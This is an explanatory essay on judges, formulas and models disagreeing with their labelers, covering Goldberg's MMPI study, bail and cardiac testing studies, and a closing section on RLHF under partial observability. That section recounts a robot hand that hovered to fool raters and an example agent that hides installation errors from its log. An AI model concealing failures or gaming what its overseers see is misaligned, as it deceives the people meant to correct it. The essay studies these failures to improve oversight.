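The equation comes from splitting both the ratings and the outcomes into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so ratings and outcomes can correlate only through their predictable parts or through their remainders. With ratings and outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the predictable parts have standard deviations of $R_s$ and $R_e$, and the remainders have $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. Each term in the equation is the product of one pair of standard deviations and the correlation between those two parts, which is $G$ for the predictable parts and $C$ for the remainders.

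Take a judge with good weights, $G=0.9$, and moderate consistency, $R_s=0.75$, on a task where $R_e=0.7$. If the judge has no valid insight beyond the formula, then $C=0$ and

$$r = 0.9\times0.7\times0.75 = 0.47.$$

Now replace the judge with the formula fitted to the judge's own ratings. The weights are the same, but the formula applies them perfectly consistently, so $R_s$ drops out:

$$G\,R_e = 0.9\times0.7 = 0.63.$$

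The formula built to imitate the judge predicts better than the judge does, even though it was built without any outcome data. The best formula, fitted to outcomes, would score 0.70, which is 0.23 higher than the judge. The judge's inconsistency accounts for 0.16 of that gap, and imperfect weights account for only 0.07.

The judge can make up for inconsistency with insight. In this example, the square roots multiply to 0.47, so each 0.1 of $C$ adds about 0.05 to the judge's accuracy. The judge is as accurate as the imitation when $C$ reaches about 0.33. That is hard to achieve because the judge's departures from their usual weights must be right fairly often, and many departures come from fatigue or distraction.

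A low $R_s$ does not always mean that a judge is erratic. The judge might be following a complicated rule with perfect consistency, but one that a weighted sum describes poorly. If the rule is good, it raises $C$.

### Models of the judge

Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) tested the idea on the task of telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their profiles on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Clinicians thought weighted sums were unsuited to this task because they believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the whole profile. Meehl had collected 861 profiles from seven hospitals and clinics and asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate each one from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with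 the patients' recorded diagnoses.

| Predictor | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Psychologists' average rating | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Simple formula using five scores | 0.44 |
| Best linear formula for all 11 scores | 0.46 |

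The models beat 25 of the 29 psychologists they imitated, and the other four comparisons were close. Goldberg also built models from part of the data and tested them on the rest, to check that the result did not depend on testing them on the cases used to build them. Models built from half of the cases won 86% of the comparisons, and those built from a tenth won 72%.

The average gain was small, and Tucker's equation shows why. The typical psychologist had $G=0.68$, $R_s=0.77$ and $C=0.08$. Inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about 0.07, but insight beyond the formula raised it by about 0.05. The clinicians were partly right that the profiles contained patterns a weighted sum would miss, but they didn't use those patterns well enough to offset their inconsistency, which would have required a $C$ of about 0.13.

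Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than modeling a typical psychologist. One psychologist's lapses tend to cancel another's, so the average was already consistent, and fitting a formula to it didn't improve it further. Averaging also preserved insights that the formula would have discarded.

The diagnoses were themselves human judgments, so they are an imperfect measure of the truth. Goldberg marked only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, meaning the questionnaire had not influenced the diagnosis. On average, the models did better than the psychologists in two of those samples and worse in the third.

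*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and their models' accuracy averaged 0.64. The judges had good weights, with an average $G$ of 0.81, but $R_s$ averaged only 0.80 and $C$ just 0.05.

The models' advantage nearly vanished when the judges were experts.

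| Judges | Number of tasks | Judge's accuracy | Model of the judge | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The experts' higher $C$ suggests that they used information the formula didn't have. $C$ was also higher in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than in tasks where the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that judges in the first kind of task relied on cues that the researchers had not recorded, which would have been available to the judges but not to the formula.

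These averages probably overstate the models' performance slightly. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and when a paper reported no value for $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth often had to assume it was zero. They also calculated the models' accuracy from $G\,R_e$ instead of testing the models on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error and other flaws in study design, which may have biased their estimates.

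The same data may explain why experience helps clinicians so little. People improved when someone told them how the cues related to the outcome, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the outcomes alone helped. The feedback clinicians get, if any, is usually just the outcome.

### Broken legs

Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule the formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, but everyone knows that a person who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out.

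The example works because the fact is easy to verify and its effect is almost certain. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker, such as a feeling that an applicant is more determined than the test scores suggest. The expert may be right about any one reason, but overriding the formula improves predictions only if the expert is right often enough.

As a formula becomes more accurate, an expert who overrides it can go from improving its results to making them worse, even with the same skill at spotting exceptions. Suppose a formula answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and an expert reverses 20 of its answers. If the expert picked those 20 at random, about 16 reversals would make a right answer wrong and 4 would fix a wrong one, leaving 68 right. The expert breaks even only if half of the reversals fix mistakes, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance.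 If the formula gets 95 right, breaking even requires ten times the chance rate.

People who are allowed to override a formula often lose part of its advantage. *Clinical versus actuarial judgment*, a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, describes a study in which Leli and Filskov tested a rule for detecting progressive brain dysfunction. The rule classified 83% of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians working alone got 58% right. When the clinicians could also see the rule's result, they got 75% right, which was still worse than following the rule every time.

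Experiments with AI systems give similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and content-creation tasks had better results. Combining the two tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. That fits the arithmetic of overrides, since someone who is worse at the task overall will usually find it hard to pick out the cases where they are better.

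Doctors can also override too little. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors made patient-care decisions on written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who had only the usual reference materials, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the doctors added nothing measurable to its answers. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from ChatGPT and, for one group, planted errors in the advice on three of six cases. That group's accuracy was about 14 points lower, although all the doctors had completed AI training. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both trials. Better models make mistakes less often, so each override is riskier on average and doctors get less practice at catching the mistakes that remain.

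An organization can use experts' insight without letting them override anything, by adding their ratings to the formula as another cue. If a formula for the outcomes has a correlation of $R_e$ without the ratings, then with them it has

$$R = \sqrt{R_e^2 + C^2\,(1-R_e^2)}.$$

In the worked example with $C=0.33$, the judge alone scores 0.63 and the formula alone 0.70, but together they reach 0.74. So a judge who scores lower than the formula can still improve it. The method needs recorded outcomes to determine how much weight to give the ratings. It would not have helped with the professor, because broken legs are too rare to affect the weights.

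### What follows for overseeing models

A model trained on labels resembles the formula fitted to a judge's ratings. It can become more accurate than its labelers by learning what they usually do without copying their lapses. In the worked example, a model that used only the labelers' own cues, V, would score 0.63, compared with their 0.47. So a model's higher accuracy is not by itself evidence that it uses an unseen cue, U.

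A score above 0.70 would be more informative, because no weighted sum of V can exceed that. Even then, the model might have found a more complicated pattern in V. Where nobody knows $R_e$, developers can at least compare the model with the average of many labelers instead of a typical one. In Goldberg's data, that comparison eliminated the typical model's advantage. If a model beats the average of a large group, the labelers' random lapses are no longer a good explanation. The remaining explanations are better use of V, including avoiding mistakes that the labelers share, and the use of U.

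The lens model also shows that a labeler's objection is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the labeler and the model in the example each answer yes for the higher-scoring half of the cases, and the correct answer is yes for the half with the highest outcomes. If all the scores follow bell curves, the two will disagree on about 23% of cases, even though the model uses the labeler's own weights and no other information. The model will be right in about 63% of those disagreements, so a developer who counted every objection as a model error would be wrong most of the time. Dismissing every objection would also be a mistake, because the labeler is right in the other 37%.

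Consistency helps only with mistakes that judges make inconsistently. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of the judges will misuse it too. A flexible model can learn more than a simple formula, including more of the judges' errors. Goldberg's formulas used only 11 scores, so they could not have learned that a psychologist was careless with the last profiles of the day. A neural network could have learned this if it could tell which profiles came last, just as the model trained on bird photographs learned to miss birds in one camera's pictures.

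People also chose and named the cues in the formulas. Anyone could read Burgess's list of 21 facts and object to one of them. A network trained on images learns its own cues, which may include a copyright tag or a trace of the X-ray machine. There is therefore little reason to trust a network that has learned a shortcut just because formulas usually match or beat experts. Kuncel and colleagues argue that formulas keep working when conditions change, because a weighted sum tolerates fairly large errors in its weights. They make an exception for a cue that suddenly reverses direction, but say the hiring literature contains no such case. In image classification, shortcuts often stop working or reverse, as when a bird that usually appears over water appears on land.

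Psychologists could settle Meehl's question because they knew the outcomes, such as who had violated parole and what grades students had earned, and could score both the clinician and the formula against them. An overseer often lacks outcomes, either because they will take years to appear or because the decision prevents anyone from observing them, as when a judge denies bail to someone who would have returned for trial. Without outcomes, the overseer can measure $R_s$ but not $G$, $R_e$ or $C$, and so can tell how consistent the labelers are but not whether they or the model are right.

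The parolees and students were not trying to score well on the formula, and in most of these studies they couldn't have known what was in it. A policy trained with RLHF does adapt to its reward model, so it can exploit a small error in the weights that would hardly matter in a formula used only for prediction.

In Meehl's example, only the person knows the decisive fact. With an advanced AI system, the decisive fact may be in a cue that only the model can use. The labeler would then find the model's answer strange, just as someone who hadn't heard about the broken leg would find it strange to predict that the professor will stay home. A model that had followed a shortcut could give an equally strange answer, and the labeler could not tell from the answer alone whether the model had used a real cue or a shortcut.

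## Deciding who is right when a model and its labelers disagree

Suppose a radiologist grades the arthritis in a knee X-ray as mild and a model rates it as severe. The radiologist may have missed some damage. The model may be wrong, perhaps because it recognized a clinic whose patients tend to have bad knees. The radiologist may have read the patient's notes, which the model never received. Or both may be right, if the radiologist graded visible damage and the model predicted pain.

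When a model and its labeler disagree, the labeler may be wrong, the model may be wrong, the labeler may have information the model lacks, or the two may be answering different questions. Several of these can be true at once.

Outcomes can show whether the model or the labeler was wrong, but only over many cases, because either can be right once by luck. They can also show whether the labeler has information the model lacks. If so, among cases the model scores equally, those the labeler rated as worse should turn out worse.

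A developer can check whether the model and its labelers are answering different questions by comparing the labelers' instructions with what the model was trained to predict. The two may also disagree because they use different thresholds. A judge who releases more defendants than a model recommends may agree with all its predictions but be more reluctant to jail people. Comparing the judge and the model at the same release rate removes that difference.

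### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade might miss something inside the knee. The standard grade, called Kellgren–Lawrence, runs from 0 to 4, and doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations.

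Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) studied 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a national study. They trained a network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported in each knee, on a 100-point scale. Among patients held back for testing, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers then calculated how much of that gap remained between patients whose knees were rated equally severe, either by the radiologist's grade or by the network's prediction.

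| Measure of severity | Racial gap remaining (points) | Racial gap explained | Income gap explained | Education gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network trained on pain | 6.1 | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The network still predicted individual patients' pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not determine which features of the knee it used.

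Since models can recognize race from chest X-rays, this network might have recognized Black patients and predicted more pain for them. It would then explain part of the racial gap in pain without having found anything wrong in the knee. Within each racial group, the network predicted pain better than the grade did, so it had found more than race, but race could still have contributed.

A stronger check was to retrain the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that they report more pain. Its predictions still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. When the training sets were the same size but included Black patients, the predictions explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference may have arisen because those sets contained more examples of damage that is common in Black patients, or because the network made some use of race.

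The researchers also trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap at the site left out of training, compared with 7% for the grade. Most of the result therefore cannot be due to the network recognizing particular sites.

Training on the radiologists' grades would probably have lost whatever the network found. As in the bird example, if labels depend only on cues that a network already reads well, using other cues does little to improve its predictions of those labels. Training on pain rewards the network for using anything in the image that is related to pain, including what the grades omit. As a check on their methods, Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the grades, and it reproduced 87% of the variation in them.

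As a secondary task, the pain network had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record. But those features together explained only 73% of the variation in its pain predictions, and accounting for them did not weaken the link between its predictions and patients' pain.

The choice of label could affect treatment. Using the network's predictions instead of the grade to decide who might qualify for knee surgery would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible, from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether surgery would help the additional patients. According to slides on the study from the National Academies, every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays matched with patients' experience of pain are much harder to find.

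### Outcomes that exist only for some decisions

Patients can report pain whatever grade the radiologist gave, but some decisions determine whether there will be an outcome to check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a small-loan company compare a model with its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan and the model predicted a default, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

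More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Suppose that officers refuse 5 of every 100 applicants whom the model would approve, and that refusing someone who would repay counts the same as approving someone who would default. The officers made five more mistakes than the model if all five applicants would have repaid, and five fewer if all five would have defaulted. The difference between the two error rates could therefore fall anywhere from 5 percentage points in the model's favor to 5 in the officers' favor, however many loans the company has made.

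In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with bail decisions. They used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose release before trial was up to a judge. They trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to return to court, the only risk that state law told judges to consider.

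Some disagreements between judges and the model could be checked against what defendants did after release. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court, compared with about 15% of all released defendants. This is good evidence that judges were missing risk. But when a judge jailed someone whom the model would have released, nobody could observe what that person would have done if released.

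Differences in leniency between judges help with this. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The comparison has four steps:

1. Check that the two groups of judges receive similar defendants. In New York, the schedule of court shifts assigned cases to judges more or less at random.
2. Take the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges. All of them have outcomes.
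3. Rank those 90 by the model's predictions and remove the 10 riskiest, as if the model had jailed them.
4. Compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the strict judges.

If 9 of the 80 people remaining in the lenient judges' group failed to appear, compared with 12 of the strict judges' 80, then lenient judges assisted by the model would have done better than strict judges at the same release rate. This comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, because the method only removes people from a group whose outcomes are already known.

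The lenient judges made the first ten jailing decisions, though, and may have used information the model lacked, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Crediting the improvement to the model assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using such information. The comparison also does not test how the model would have handled the ten defendants the lenient judges jailed.

To estimate what would happen if the model decided every case, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make a stronger assumption, that jailed and released defendants with similar records are equally risky. This let them fill in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants using the outcomes of similar released ones. On that assumption, following the model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. These figures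 are too high if judges jailed people because of real warning signs missing from the records.

Judges might also have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and racial disparities at the same time. Different aims are therefore a less likely explanation for the judges' results, though this finding cannot cover every reason a judge might have. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

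### Doctors' mistakes and doctors' private information

An emergency doctor can see how ill a patient looks and hear how they describe their symptoms, but a model trained on hospital records doesn't receive this information. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) tried to distinguish doctors' mistakes from decisions based on such information. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital from 2010 to 2015 and trained a model to predict whether tests for a blocked heart artery would find one. They used the model only to identify groups of patients for whom doctors might be making mistakes, then checked what had happened to those patients.

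Doctors had tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and few of those tests found anything. Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. The average across all tests was $89,714, which made testing look worthwhile overall and obscured how many tests were wasteful.

Untested patients had no test results, and doctors may have had good reasons not to test them. For some patients, the researchers had electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that they had left out of the main model. Adding the ECGs lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all the untested patients whom the model had rated riskiest. The doctors had useful information that the model lacked. If the researchers had assumed that untested patients were as sick as tested patients with similar records, they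 would have blamed doctors for mistakes the doctors had not made.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at untested patients' health over the next 30 days. If doctors had been right to skip the test, the patients whom the model rated as high risk should have stayed well. But they suffered serious heart problems at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines, and a third of these events led to death. It is unlikely that the main reason for skipping the test was that doctors recognized the danger but judged the patients too frail for invasive treatment, because many of these patients had not even received an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order on the slightest suspicion of heart trouble.

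Differences between hospital shifts provided further evidence, much as differences between judges did for bail. Some shifts tested more than others, and which staff a patient saw depended on when they arrived. Averaged over all patients, arriving during a shift that tested more made no statistically significant difference to health. But among patients the model rated as high risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were 2.5 percentage points (32%) less likely to die in the following year.

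Finding both too much and too little testing also helps distinguish mistakes from different aims. A doctor who earns money from tests may set a lower threshold for ordering them. If that doctor still judges risk accurately, they will test too many low-risk patients but won't neglect high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both over-testing and neglect, so financial incentives alone cannot easily explain the pattern. The researchers suggest that doctors judged risk too simply and overweighted obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

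This is stronger evidence than a disagreement between doctors and a model, because it rests on deaths and heart problems, which didn't depend on either side's opinion. But it applies to groups, and a doctor may still have had a good reason not to test a particular patient with a high score.

### Giving people and models the same inputs

Another way to deal with private information is to give people and the model the same material. Any difference in accuracy between them then cannot be due to people having extra information.

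In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues did this with the UK Employment Tribunal, which rules on disputes between workers and employers. They collected 33,158 claims and held back 1,128 for testing. Two PhD students specializing in employment law predicted whether each test claim would end in a win, a loss or something else, such as a postponement. The students and the models both received only a short summary of the facts and a few words describing the claim. Another expert read the full judgments and recorded the actual outcomes.

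Watson and colleagues scored the predictions by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of an outcome that were correct with the share of actual cases of that outcome that were correctly predicted. A perfect score is 1. The students scored about 0.51. The best model, which used only three-word phrases, scored 0.62. DeepSeek, a language model, scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five.

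The best model seemed to predict the outcomes of claims better than specialists did. But the summaries came from judgments written after the tribunal had decided, and some contained language that revealed the result. The students flagged about a quarter of the test claims for such language, and most of the models did better on those claims than on the rest.

To measure how much such language mattered, the researchers used DeepSeek to identify which of the 5,000 phrases used by the best model hinted at the outcome, and it found 200. They then ran three experiments.

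| Phrases the model could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 0.561 |
| All in training, suspect phrases removed for the test | 0.609 |
| Suspect phrases removed before training | 0.616 |

The model still beat the students when given only the suspect phrases, so its higher score need not reflect better legal judgment. Watson and colleagues also conclude that a model can predict well without these phrases, but that conclusion is less secure because the list of phrases is unreliable. Two legal reviewers who checked 30 phrases agreed with each other on 73% of them, and DeepSeek agreed with one reviewer on 67% and with the other on 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from," may just name a type of claim. Removing the listed phrases probably deleted some legitimate cues and left some giveaways.

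The students and models also had different preparation. The models had trained on about 32,000 labeled claims and had learned from them how often each outcome occurred. The students had their legal training, a page or two of instructions and a suggested pace of about a minute and a half per claim. They might have done better with practice on past claims and feedback on the results.

Even when people and the model get the same inputs, the model may outperform them by using cues in the material that people can't perceive. A third comparison, with people who have everything they normally use, would help. The difference between the two groups of people would show how much the extra information is worth to them.

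### When outcomes are late, costly, ambiguous or shaped by advice

Overseers most need to settle disagreements where good outcome data are hardest to get. When outcomes take years to appear, developers can test a new model on old cases if its training data did not reveal the results. Watson and colleagues warn that a language model's training data may include published judgments or later commentary on them, so the model may be reproducing a known result when it appears to predict one. Recent cases avoid this problem but have fewer long-term outcomes. An early substitute, such as heart problems within 30 days, helps only if it is closely related to the result that matters.

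If outcomes are hard to obtain, an overseer can investigate a random sample of disagreements. Suppose a model and its labelers disagree on 10,000 cases, and a thorough investigation of 100 finds the model right in 70. The model is then probably right in 61% to 79% of the 10,000. The sample has to be random. Investigating only the cases labelers find suspicious would recreate the selective labels problem, because nobody would check the model's mistakes that look plausible.

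Some questions, such as whether a reply is respectful or a research plan is promising, may have no outcome that everyone accepts. Developers then can't use outcomes to decide who is right, but they can still check whether the labelers and the model are answering the same question. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that people who label the relevant facts tend to report more rule violations than people who judge directly whether someone has broken the rule. A model trained on factual labels can therefore be harsher than the people it is meant to imitate.

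An overseer can also match inputs by giving labelers the information behind a model's answer and seeing whether they change their minds. If they do, missing information may have caused the disagreement, but a persuasive and mistaken explanation could also have changed their minds.

A model's advice can also change the outcome that would have tested it. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors treat the patient in time, the prediction will look like a false alarm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) address this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by randomly choosing the cases in which the decision-maker sees the advice.

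Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without advice and another 1,000 with it. Without advice, they release 700 people, of whom 100 commit a new crime. With advice, they release 720, of whom 90 do. The number of released people who commit no new crime rises from 600 to 630. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released. The judges must therefore have imposed unnecessary conditions on about 30 fewer people with advice, even though nobody can identify those people or count all the unnecessary conditions in either group.

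Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges either required cash bail or released people without a deposit. In a random subset of cases, they saw a recommendation based on a score calculated from age and criminal history. Judges agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their error rate did not change significantly. Following the score in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly by requiring cash bail unnecessarily. A language model also did worse than the judges.

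These interim results are a reason for caution about the large gains Kleinberg and colleagues estimated, but the two studies tested different tools. The Wisconsin recommendations were also harsher than the judges' decisions, so some of the extra errors may come from a stricter threshold rather than worse predictions.

Randomly assigning which cases receive advice remains informative when the advice affects outcomes, but it measures whether the advice helps people decide, not who is right in a particular disagreement. For a model acting alone, it gives only a range of possible error rates. It also requires that advice affect outcomes only through the decision, and that advice in one case not influence another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make it more plausible that cases did not influence each other. This condition would often fail for an AI agent whose actions build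 on one another.

Comparisons of leniency could also work when several people review an AI agent's proposed actions. Developers could assign proposals to reviewers at random, follow up the ones that the most permissive reviewers approved, and test whether a model would have chosen better ones to block. But this would provide no evidence about proposals that every reviewer blocks, including good ones that look wrong because they depend on a cue no reviewer can perceive. Someone would have to carry out some of those proposals to learn whether the model was right. That risk is reasonable for a lender making a few small loans, but not for an overseer when an action might cause irreversible harm.

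## Training for approval when people see only part of what happened

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball. Because people could not judge depth in the flat image, they sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount this example in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

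A policy that acts partly determines what its labelers see, unlike a classifier sorting fixed photographs, and this makes rare labeling mistakes much more harmful. Suppose that in 1,000 random attempts, one ends in a real grasp and ten end with the hand hovering in front of the ball in a way that looks like a grasp. Labelers approve all eleven and reject the rest. The labels are 99% accurate, but ten of the eleven approvals are for hovering. Because training makes approved behavior more common, the policy may soon hover in most attempts, and most of the labels will then be wrong.

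### Rewarding what labelers believe

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a policy under partial observability. Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt. Its return, $G(s)$, is the total reward it deserves by the labeler's own standards. The labeler sees only an observation, $O(s)$, such as a video or a log file. From this they form a belief, $B(s'\mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each sequence of events $s'$ that might have happened. They value the attempt at its average return under that belief:

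$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

When labelers compare two attempts, their choices follow the usual rule for reward models, with believed returns in place of scores.

Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as judgments of what happened, although labelers are judging what they believe happened. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in believed return, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the believed return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Training on that reward model then favors the policy with the highest average believed return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, rather than the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always produce the same observation.

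A more accurate reward model would not help. Even if it took the full record as input, including the unseen cues U, and predicted every label perfectly, it would still have learned $G_{\text{obs}}$.

The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ depends on labelers not knowing the policy. Labelers who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved would still misjudge individual attempts, but they would be right on average, so the gap would vanish. Labelers could get closer to that knowledge by investigating some attempts and learning what has usually happened when they see a given observation. But training keeps changing the policy, so what they learn about one version may not apply to the next.

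### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Labelers can overestimate an attempt or underestimate it. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

$\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are the averages of these errors over the attempts that policy $\pi$ makes. Two kinds of bad behavior can then be defined by comparing $\pi$ with a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

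- **Deceptive inflation** means that labelers overestimate $\pi$ more than the reference and that $\pi$ looks better to them: $\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- **Overjustification** means that labelers underestimate $\pi$ less than the reference but that $\pi$ is actually worse: $\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

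In overjustification, a model gives up real value to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor describing the past week's work. The student could have described it in 15 minutes and used the remaining time to plan what to do next.

Let the policy $\pi^*$ maximize $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let the trained policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$. They prove, as their main theorem, that if the same events always produce the same observation, then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

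The reason is short. Believed return minus true return is overestimation minus underestimation, so every policy satisfies

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the left side is larger for $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

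The theorem does not quantify how much value is lost. It also describes policies that are optimal for their training reward, and real training may not produce such policies.

### An agent that hides error messages

Lang and colleagues illustrate both problems with an agent that installs software while labelers read only its log. The agent first installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. Hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$ points, because labelers would dislike it if they knew.

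A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. Let $p_H$ be the probability labelers assign to a hidden failure. The table shows the average returns when the installation has a 50% chance of success, $r=1$ and $p_H=0.5$.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
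| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Labelers value the ambiguous log at −2, halfway between the values of stopping (1) and hiding a failure (−5). They value a visible failure at −4, so hiding a failure looks 2 points better than leaving it visible, although it is 1 point worse. In this example of deceptive inflation, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, and labelers overestimate its value by 1.5 points on average.

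More suspicious labelers would prevent this, but they would have to be very suspicious. Hiding stops paying only when

$$p_H>\frac{5}{5+r},$$

which is 83% for $r=1$. When Lang and colleagues trained policies with simulated labelers, the behavior switched exactly where this formula predicts.

Labelers' suspicion causes a different problem when the installation is unlikely to work. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop, for a return of 1. But if labelers are 90% sure that the ambiguous log means a hidden failure, they estimate the return from stopping at −4.4. They correctly estimate the return from an attempt with errors logged at −2.5, so RLHF selects that. In this example of overjustification, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show labelers that it isn't hiding anything.

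If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, ordinary RLHF never trains the model to stop, however suspicious the labelers are. Stopping leaves the ambiguous log. An attempt with hidden errors leaves the same log when it fails and a much better one when it succeeds, so on average it looks better than stopping.

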